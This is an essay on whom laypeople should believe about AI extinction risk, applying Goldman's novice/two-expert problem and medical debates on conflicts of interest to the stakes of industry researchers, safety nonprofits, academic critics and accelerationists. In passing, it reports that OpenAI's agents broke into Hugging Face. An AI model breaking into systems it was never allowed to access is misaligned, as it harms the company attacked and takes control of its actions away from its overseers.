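# Conflicts of interest and whom to believe about AI risk

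## The layperson's problem and the charge of interest

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Almost everyone who speaks publicly on the question has money, status or a cause at stake in what others believe. Companies raise capital on the promise of AI, campaign groups need donors, scholars need readers and grants, and investors would like fewer rules. Philosophers use the term "novice" for someone who cannot judge a technical question directly and must choose whom to believe. A novice can learn about these stakes far more easily than about the technology. How the novice should use that knowledge is an old question in the theory of testimony, and the AI dispute has made it pressing.

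A warning about AI reached a very large audience in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was no marketing stunt. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quoted Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many readers took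 Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Richard Seymour, in the Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He still calls their warnings a sales pitch, because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also looks like one that deserves enormous investment. Both can be true, since Hubinger's sincerity depends on what he believes and the warning's success as a pitch depends on who profits from it. A reader who settled both points would still not know whether 10 percent is anywhere near right.

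Asking another expert doesn't help either. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall quotes Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies plausible. Both men know far more about AI than the reader does, yet they disagree about how soon the danger could come.

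### Two experts and a novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this predicament its standard form, the novice/two-expert problem, in *Experts* (2001). A novice faces two people who claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them as a test, so she cannot check their answers against her own, as one physicist can with another. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to trust one more than the other. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

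Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help a novice decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. She can listen to the arguments that each gives for their own view and against the other's. She can ask how many other experts side with each. She can consult the judgement of people qualified to rate experts, including the degrees and posts they have conferred. She can look for interests and biases that might lie behind either expert's claims. Finally, she can check their track records to see how often each has been right.

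None of these sources of evidence is easy to use. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. He thinks she may sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and may take this as a sign of greater command of the subject, but he concedes that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. He rates track records as perhaps her best source. They help because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become obvious to everybody. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves.

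A forecast of extinction is hard to test this way. Confirmation would come too late to help anyone, and a safe decade is the outcome that someone who put the risk at 10 percent would have thought most likely. Coxon's or Marcus's smaller predictions can still be checked, so this source of evidence has some use. But even there the novice has to judge without part of the evidence, because the companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out, and have early training data on later models months ahead.

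Arguments about AI risk probably turn to motive so quickly because laypeople can learn about an expert's interests more easily than they can assess technical claims. Goldman remarks that facts about an expert's interests are often among the more accessible things a novice can learn. For example, someone who cannot follow a machine learning paper can still understand that its author owns shares in an AI company.

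### Goldman's rule on interests

The rule applies when the novice has excellent evidence of a distorting bias in one expert, no evidence of such bias in the rival, and no other basis for trusting one more than the other. She is then justified in trusting the unbiased expert more.

The layperson can conclude only that the biased expert is less credible than the other, not that the biased expert is wrong or that she should believe the other outright. Goldman takes from common sense the rule that when two people give conflicting reports and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility relative to the other. He adds that an interest can also bias a sincere opinion. His examples are an expert witness who regularly testifies for the defence, whose future work depends on performing well now, and a study which found that the conclusions of cancer-drug research differed by type of sponsor.

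In the AI dispute the second condition almost never holds. Coxon worked for two of the companies he criticised, and Marcus has years of published scepticism to protect. Goldman grants that both experts often have interests that compromise them, but says the novice may still use the information where there is "a non-negligible difference" between the two. He does not say how she should measure that difference when, for example, one expert holds shares and the other has staked a reputation on being right. Money can be counted, but the amount does not measure how strongly it influences an expert's judgement, which is what she needs to compare.

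Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, partly because a novice is so unlikely to notice it. Some fields leave out certain points of view and so fail to gather or appreciate the evidence those views would bring to light. Others depend on grants, and their members may habitually overstate the evidence for their findings, especially to outsiders, as they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. In such a field, the novice loses her evidence about interests. An expert's credentials and his colleagues' agreement also become less reliable guides, because those colleagues and the authorities who certify him may all share the same bias.

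Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts makes the damage exact. Let H be the claim in dispute, and write X(H) and Y(H) for two experts' believing it. What the novice should take from their agreement depends on a likelihood ratio, the probability of that agreement if H is true divided by its probability if H is false:

[P(X(H) | H) × P(Y(H) | X(H) and H)] ÷ [P(X(H) | not H) × P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)]

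If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the two terms for Y cancel, and Y's agreement adds nothing to X's. For example, if X has a 0.8 probability of believing H when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, the ratio is 2. If Y follows X nine times in ten either way, the ratio for both together is 0.72 divided by 0.36, which is still 2. Goldman's examples are a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour, but a shared funding interest would have the same effect if it made colleagues agree whether or not the claim was true.

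This point applies directly to the events of September. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. A novice can treat that pattern as evidence only if those employees would have been less likely to share the concern had it been unfounded, which is hard to know from outside.

### Stake, conflict of interest, bias and error

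Goldman states his rule in terms of bias, but the person in his illustration only has a reason to lie. Most accusations in the AI dispute fail to distinguish the two. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a stake could distort a judgement that others trust the speaker to make well. A bias is a systematic lean in what someone believes or reports, which a stake may or may not cause. A false claim is one that does not fit the facts.

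Goldman's regular defence witness might be a metallurgist. A ladder manufacturer pays her fee, and its lawyers will hire her again if she does well. The jury relies on her to say why a ladder broke, so she has a stake and a conflict of interest before she testifies. She examines the fracture, finds that the owner had drilled holes in the rail, and tells the court so. She would have said the same if the injured man's lawyers had hired her, so she is not biased, and what she says is true. A juror who learns about her fee learns about the stake and the conflict, but not yet whether she is biased or whether her testimony is true.

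An amateur with nothing to gain can also be biased and badly wrong, and a biased witness can happen to be right. A novice typically discovers that an AI expert has a stake in the question. To infer bias from that, she needs some idea of how often stakes of that kind distort judgements of that kind. This is an empirical question, and she can't settle it by looking at the size of a shareholding or how indignant a critic is.

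### The four camps

Four groups do most of the public arguing about AI risk. Industry researchers work for the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They disagree about the danger, and Marks names "commercial incentives" as one reason developers continue despite it, alongside the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

Safety nonprofits, such as the Future of Life Institute, are research and campaign groups that warn of catastrophic AI risk and get most of their funding from philanthropy.

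Academic critics are scholars who think that talk of catastrophe is overblown and hides the harms AI does now. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour's article applies the word to the extinction warnings.

Accelerationists are investors, founders and writers who want faster AI development and oppose most restraints on it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. The three writers complain that the safety community offers no single standard argument to respond to.

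Many people belong to more than one camp, or move between them. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes the Future of Life Institute as backed by Elon Musk, whom Seymour lists among the early investors in OpenAI. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and joined OpenAI's board in the same week he spoke up in support of the warning. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he still holds equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he accuses of gambling with people's lives. Marcus goes further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calling those who warn of doom only "nominally independent" of the largest technology firms and blaming them for adding to the hype.

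### The symmetric-motive argument

If every camp has a stake, every camp can bring the charge of interest against the others. Marshall noticed left-leaning critics of AI rejecting Coxon's warning by reflex, as one more attempt by the industry to frighten people, and thought the response came too easily to them. A campaigner can reply that a critic's standing depends on the danger being exaggerated, and an accelerationist can point to the campaigner's donors. After enough rounds of this a tired listener may reason as follows:

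1. Every side in the dispute has a stake in what the public believes.
2. A consideration that applies to every side favours none of them.
3. So stakes favour no side, and a layperson should ignore them.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) defends a related but more careful argument. He goes through Goldman's sources of evidence and argues that novices cannot use them to settle a lasting dispute unless they already trust the right people. His example for interests is climate change. People discount climate sceptics because some have financial reasons to deceive, and the sceptics say the same of climate scientists, whose salaries often depend on grants and who care about prestige. The usual reply is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy answers that gathering strong evidence against the consensus,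 if there were any, would take years and the help of many laboratories, and that the same financial and social pressures would make such research hard to start.

He says outright that he is not putting climate scientists on a level with the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes climate science. But he claims that a novice cannot establish how the pressures on the two differ, because judging how far incentives distort a debate takes expertise in the field.

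That is a claim about what novices can find out, and the symmetric-motive argument needs a claim of that kind because its second premise is false as it stands. If one person owes ten dollars and another owes ten thousand, a lender would be foolish to ignore their debts just because both have some. The conclusion follows only if the stakes in the AI dispute are roughly equal, which does not follow from everyone's having one, or if laypeople could not tell that they were unequal. Levy's case that laypeople could not tell is strong on how a stake affects what an expert believes. It is much weaker on whether the stake exists and how large it is, since reading a funding disclosure takes no training in machine learning.

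## Money on each side of the AI risk dispute

Laypeople can see only part of the money in the AI risk dispute, because disclosure rules don't cover everyone. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their owners and risks, and it requires political committees to report their donors. OpenAI, which is not publicly listed, does not have to make the same disclosures, and no rule requires authors to reveal their royalties. Many of the sums people quote in this dispute come from unnamed investors or from opponents' own calculations.

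### Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares when Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September 2026. It had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds as $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a stock-market debut. A group of companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was to provide another $26 billion.

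Most reports valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives two values for the company at that price. It was worth $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which adds shares that people have a right to receive later. The $1.5 trillion figure fits only the fully diluted count (1.8 × 83 ÷ 97.17 is about 1.54). Counting only existing shares, the offer price implied about $1.1 trillion, so a critic and a defender of the company could quote values $400 billion apart and both be right.

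Amazon holds nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That would leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The founders would still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they choose. It would also mean more money for the new public benefit fund to which the company plans to give 5 percent of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the offer price.

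Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the listing made many of them rich on paper. Dina reports that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, but that many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until the spring of 2027. Suppose a researcher owns 100,000 shares and sells 10,000. If the price then falls by a tenth from the first day's close, her other 90,000 shares lose about $875,000 in value while she is unable to sell them. The bank Truist studied 32 of the biggest listings ever and found that more than half of the companies' share prices fell by at least 50 percent at some point in the first year.

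A lock-up of this kind restricts shares that people already own, while vesting decides when they come to own them. Start-ups usually promise staff shares that become theirs in instalments, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the remaining instalments. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel even vested equity if a departing employee refused to promise not to criticise the company. An employee who holds shares normally benefits from any statement that raises their price, whoever makes it. Those exit papers tied a person's equity to their own speech, which is a much more direct conflict. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised after journalists published the terms. OpenAI dropped them, so Coxon can now criticise the company and keep his shares in it.

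OpenAI has delayed its IPO. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By 1 December the company planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised so far at about $11 billion. None of these sums comes from a filing, and an asking valuation is weaker evidence than one investors have paid.

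Altman is unusual among the executives because, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), his fortune comes mostly from stakes in hundreds of start-ups, including fusion energy and biotechnology companies, and not from OpenAI equity. Someone who checked only his OpenAI shareholding would underestimate how much he gains if people believe that AI is about to transform the economy. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that helps to control OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company, so its capacity to give rises and falls with OpenAI's value. In Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *$300 Billion: Why Are the AI Giants Turning to Philanthropy?*, a spokesman for the foundation says that it has given out $855 million since March 2026.

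### Venture capital and political committees

Accelerationists' money is mostly in venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and sell them years later. Outsiders can learn which companies a fund has backed but seldom how much of each it owns, so this money is harder to follow than election spending. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders have argued most loudly against restraints on AI, has invested in OpenAI and several of its rivals. Rules that slowed those companies would probably cost it money.

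Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other press reports have put its total above $140 million. But by mid-October 2026, the committee and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million in cash, together less than half of the launch figure. Running costs may explain part of the gap. Another part is a $25 million donation that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's staff objected. The committee reported no new donations for the latest quarter, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted his donation.

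The sums reported to the Federal Election Commission are more trustworthy than those announced at the launch, because backers who announce a huge budget want politicians to fear it, whether or not they spend it. Hashim's verdict that the committee is in trouble also calls for some caution. His publication, Transformer, reported on Brockman's gift and, by its own account, helped provoke the staff revolt. It also belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received grants from the largest funder of safety nonprofits. The filings are public, so readers who distrust him can check them.

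Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Innovation Council Action plans to spend over $100 million on Republicans and has the blessing of David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI. The group's donors remain unknown, so readers cannot tell whose interest the money would serve. Sacks's own interest is easier to establish, since government ethics waivers allowed him to keep stakes in AI companies while he advised on AI policy.

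Some political money may go to people who try to influence the public without disclosing that they were paid. In January 2026, Johnston reported in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He thought the posts hinted at a coordinated campaign and asked whether somebody had paid for it. Similar wording is some evidence of a paid campaign, but people on the same side of an argument also copy each other without being paid.

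### Grants to safety nonprofits

Most of the money for safety nonprofits comes from a few rich people. The largest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. One of its grantees is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in as an outside investigator after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. These ties could bias Redwood in opposite directions, because its main funder would hardly mind an alarming report, while OpenAI, which might prefer a milder one, decides whether to invite Redwood again.

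The other large donor often mentioned is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through vehicles such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also invests in the industry. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in an independent newsletter, reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and sits in on its board meetings as an observer. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings. SaferAI has marked companies down three times, so its ratings are not always favorable. The newsletter's complaint, which applies even if every rating is fair, is that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, whereas an early investor in a drug company who paid for an evaluation of its drug would have to declare the connection.

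Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. These holdings tie the warning camp financially to the companies it warns about, and the tie may soon grow stronger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this figure is a modelled projection and assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year in a blog post in May. Both estimates depend on the share prices of the same few companies, so they are not independent evidence. Not all of the money would go to AI safety, as WFTV found charities for global health and animal welfare hoping for a share.

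In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, and its chief executive later gave $1 million of his own, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. In October Public First passed another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long championed AI safety laws. Other safety committees are smaller. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations that month, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Some of the money on this side comes from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks and other accelerationists call Anthropic's role regulatory capture, meaning that an established firm is helping to write rules that will burden its smaller competitors. The donations are documented, but Anthropic's leaders could have made the same ones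 simply because they thought regulation was necessary.

Safety groups also pay people to spread their message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Viewers who would not have sought out a campaign group heard its message from a presenter they already liked. They need to know about the sponsorship for the same reason as readers of Johnston's influencers.

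### What academic critics live on

Nobody seems to have added up the critics' money, and the public amounts are far smaller. A tenured professor's salary doesn't depend on her views about extinction, so it is about the least compromising money in the dispute. Institutes are more exposed to conflicts of interest. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power that AI gives to large companies, relies mainly on charitable foundations. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, worked at Microsoft and Google when they set it up in 2017. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, opened the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors, about a tenth of Redwood's grant from Coefficient.

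Foundations that support work on inequality, labour and civil rights reward the belief that AI's present harms deserve most of the attention. A critic who came to fear extinction instead might lose their grants, but she could apply to funders with much more to spend, so her financial reason to keep her opinion is weaker than it first appears. The same is true to some degree of a safety researcher, who could often find a well-paid job at an AI company if she lost her fears.

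Some academic sceptics have large sums at stake. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, worked for Meta for twelve years while he held a chair at New York University. He then founded a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It builds systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun has long argued that the language models of OpenAI and Anthropic will never reach human-level intelligence. His company is worth more if he is right. He held this view for years before he founded the company, so the investment cannot have caused it, but it could make him slower to give it up.

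People in every camp earn money from books. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, a year after Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The titles show which conclusions buyers paid for, but the writers' earnings are private. For most such books, royalties probably matter less than the invitations and standing that follow.

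### The rival money maps

Several people have tried to trace the money behind the other side, in one case through the courts. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company sent subpoenas to Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, and to six other nonprofits that had criticised it. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI wanted the nonprofits' communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that other groups had spoken out against OpenAI's restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

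OpenAI may reasonably want to know whether Musk is paying his supporters. But it also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, which are hard to connect to Musk's lawsuit. Johnston's own organisation, the Midas Project, also received a request from OpenAI, so he has a grievance against the company that readers of his investigations should know about.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who writes a newsletter about what she regards as AI panic, has produced the best-known count of funding for AI safety. She has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and careers. Fortune (2025) reported that her total passed $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy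 "by far" the largest donor. Open Philanthropy disputed her account.

Two earlier summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her arithmetic is right, but it adds an endowment to grants. Grants are money donors have already given to work on AI risk, while the institute might spend its endowment later, on AI or on its other causes. Most of the $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. By October 2026 her figure had reached nearly $3 billion, which included projected giving as well as past grants.

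Weiss-Blatt has her own position to defend. *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) attacks a documentary for treating Yudkowsky as the equal of Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist, and calls him "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". With that opinion, she has no reason to look for ways to reduce her funding total. Her list of donors is still accurate, since Moskovitz and Tallinn fund much of the field and say so.

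In November 2025 Sacks cited her research for his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. A spending total alone doesn't prove that. If a billion dollars went on research papers and salaries, it may have changed few minds, and people can distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or dislike the companies. Leading the Future was spending on the opposite message in 2026, yet Hashim and Irwin describe voters as overwhelmingly in favour of regulation. ControlAI's 8,000 views suggest that a campaign group reaches few people by itself, but millions watched its sponsored videos, which is some evidence for Sacks's claim. Paid persuasion does happen, but he has not shown that it explains the polls.

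The largest total comes from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the report puts spending by a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Coefficient said at the end of 2025 that it had directed more than $4 billion in its history, and much of that went to global health and farm animal welfare. The $5.9 billion total for "doomers" is hard to reach without counting money for causes like these. The report also counts more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor long before AI became an election issue, so those donations are also weak evidence of spending on AI. The Post article quotes Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, which belongs to the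 same network as Leading the Future.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, published the most ambitious of these investigations. Its writers argue that effective altruists planned a campaign in advance and used the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Some of their evidence is about money and could in principle be checked, such as the grants that Redwood and Encode have received. Much of the rest is about social ties, such as who has an account on the movement's online forum, who married whom, and whom Redwood's founder used to date.

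The writers also report that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. This shows preparation, but almost anyone who gives a newspaper an interview prepares in the same way. Proving a plan to exploit the Hugging Face affair would take evidence from before it happened, and they offer none. Their article names Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. It describes the two leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, one of the nonprofits behind the open letter, by their links to effective altruism and leaves out that both once worked at OpenAI. That omission matters because their time at OpenAI is a more obvious source of their opinions about the company than their donors are. The paper discloses nothing about its own funding in the article.

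On the critics' side, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports a smaller sum, $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and uses it to argue that fear of superintelligence draws resources. AlgorithmWatch is a nonprofit that works on the present harms of automated systems, so it competes with safety groups for attention. Its figure is much smaller than Weiss-Blatt's largely because it covers one donor and one kind of work. The counts differ mostly in what they include as AI safety money. A reader should check whether a total includes endowments, pledges or other causes before questioning the compiler's honesty.

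### Keeping the money after a change of mind

For a novice deciding whom to believe, the size of a speaker's financial stake matters less than what would happen to it if she publicly changed her mind. The table shows typical cases, with amounts given only to the nearest order of magnitude.

| Camp | Source of money | Order of magnitude | Belief the money rewards | Could the speaker keep it after changing their mind? |
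|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | Salary and company shares | Millions of dollars for many staff; billions for founders | AI will be very powerful, and this company should build it | Vested shares, yes; unvested shares and salary, only while employed |
| Accelerationists | Venture holdings | Billions across a large fund | AI will pay, and rules would get in the way | Yes, though the rules they came to favour might lower the value |
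| Safety nonprofits | Grants from a few donors | Tens of millions for a large group; a billion or more for the field so far | The danger is grave, and research or regulation can reduce it | The present grant, usually; the next one, probably not |
| Academic critics | Salaries, foundation grants, books | A few million for an institute; about $1 billion in LeCun's start-up | Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, or today's methods are a dead end | Salary, yes; grants and investors' support, less surely |

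The table treats each stake as rewarding one belief, but several create incentives in both directions. Anthropic's shares rise if investors expect its systems to do a large part of the world's work, and fall if lawmakers decide that the same systems are too dangerous to sell. CBS News cited fear of a Democratic crackdown after the midterm elections as one reason AI shares had swung in the weeks before the listing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. Companies have a legal motive to list such risks, because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. A company's stake alone doesn't show whether such warnings also serve as sales talk.

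Some investors have money on both sides of the dispute. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion and promises a single product, "a safe superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company is attractive to investors only if superintelligence is both possible and hard to make safe. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway's firm were among its first backers, and both also gave money to Leading the Future.

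If the donors behind the safety nonprofits persuade governments to slow AI down, the shares that pay for their grants may fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked other people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and said he suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed. One person guessed that the chance was above 10 percent. Another comment was that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be far less useful if AI had stalled.

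## Careers, reputations and beliefs as stakes

Someone who changes her mind about AI risk can lose things that financial disclosures don't list. She may have to take back years of published statements, and friends who share her old opinion may think less of her. Reporters who used to call her for that opinion will go to somebody else. If her job is to reduce a danger she now thinks is imaginary, she can hardly go on doing it. If she belongs to a political movement, she may end up arguing against her allies.

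Medical researchers have argued for years about how to handle stakes of this kind. In *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, the World Association of Medical Editors counts "intellectual passion", the tendency to favour positions one has already taken, as a competing interest. An extreme case is William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same and falsified data to support the claim, as *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and he lost his medical licence.

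### The dispute in medicine

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, accept that every scientist has beliefs, rivals and ambitions that affect her work, but they object to calling these conflicts of interest. They think a person could in principle get rid of a real conflict, as a scientist can by selling her shares, whereas she can't undo her training. They add that a real conflict pushes in a predictable direction. Research paid for by drug or tobacco companies tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Money also influences whole fields as well as individual scientists. Bero and Grundy say that Coca-Cola's sponsorship led obesity research to concentrate on exercise and leave out diet.

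Bero and Grundy worry that if disclosure forms list beliefs and experiences next to payments, conflicts will look so common that nobody will try to remove them. They also see a danger in excluding people for their opinions, and cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". In that analysis, every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug.

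Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, who work at the same university as Bero and Grundy, reject almost all of this in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2017). They see no reason why a belief or an ambition cannot conflict with a duty as money can. Companies often mix the two. A drug firm that pays a doctor to speak, for example, also flatters her by treating her as a leading expert. Beliefs can also have effects as far-reaching as those of money. In several countries, legislators' and scientists' Christian views about embryos kept public funds from stem-cell research. A stake that cannot be removed can still be managed. A committee member whose own illness a new drug might treat can tell the others, join the discussion and give up her vote. They call the fear that such disclosures will distract people from money "anxiety rather than evidence".

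One of their main examples, the Tuskegee study, is weaker than it looks. American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease, which shows how much harm scientific curiosity can do to patients, but not that curiosity made the researchers report something false. McBride is the better example for someone deciding whether to believe a scientist, although a single fraud can't show how common such distortion is.

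The evidence on that question is thin. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues found a small number of observational studies of uneven quality, whose results other researchers have rarely replicated. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) counted opinions instead. Of 206 papers, 96 percent treated non-financial interests as conflicts of interest and about 3 percent did not. But 45 percent of the papers were editorials, letters and other commentary, and scholars who don't consider non-financial interests to be conflicts of interest have little reason to write about them.

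### What carries over to AI

Wiersma and colleagues are right that any stake that could distort a trusted judgement can create a conflict of interest, whether or not it is money. Bero and Grundy's test of whether a stake can be removed matters to a journal editor, who can ask an author to sell her shares. A novice listening to Hubinger or Marcus can't ask them to give anything up. She only needs to know whether a stake is likely to distort what they think, and a reputation, which nobody can sell, might worry her more than shares.

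Their point about direction holds for a student who has not yet taken a side. But after someone has published warnings, or doubts, for twenty years, their reputation biases them in one direction as predictably as a shareholding would. Their point about reach applies better here. Marcus's pride in his record affects his own writing, but a donor can pay hundreds of people to work on a problem. Many donors in AI safety seem to act from conviction, so their money spreads their beliefs just as Coca-Cola's money spread a commercial interest.

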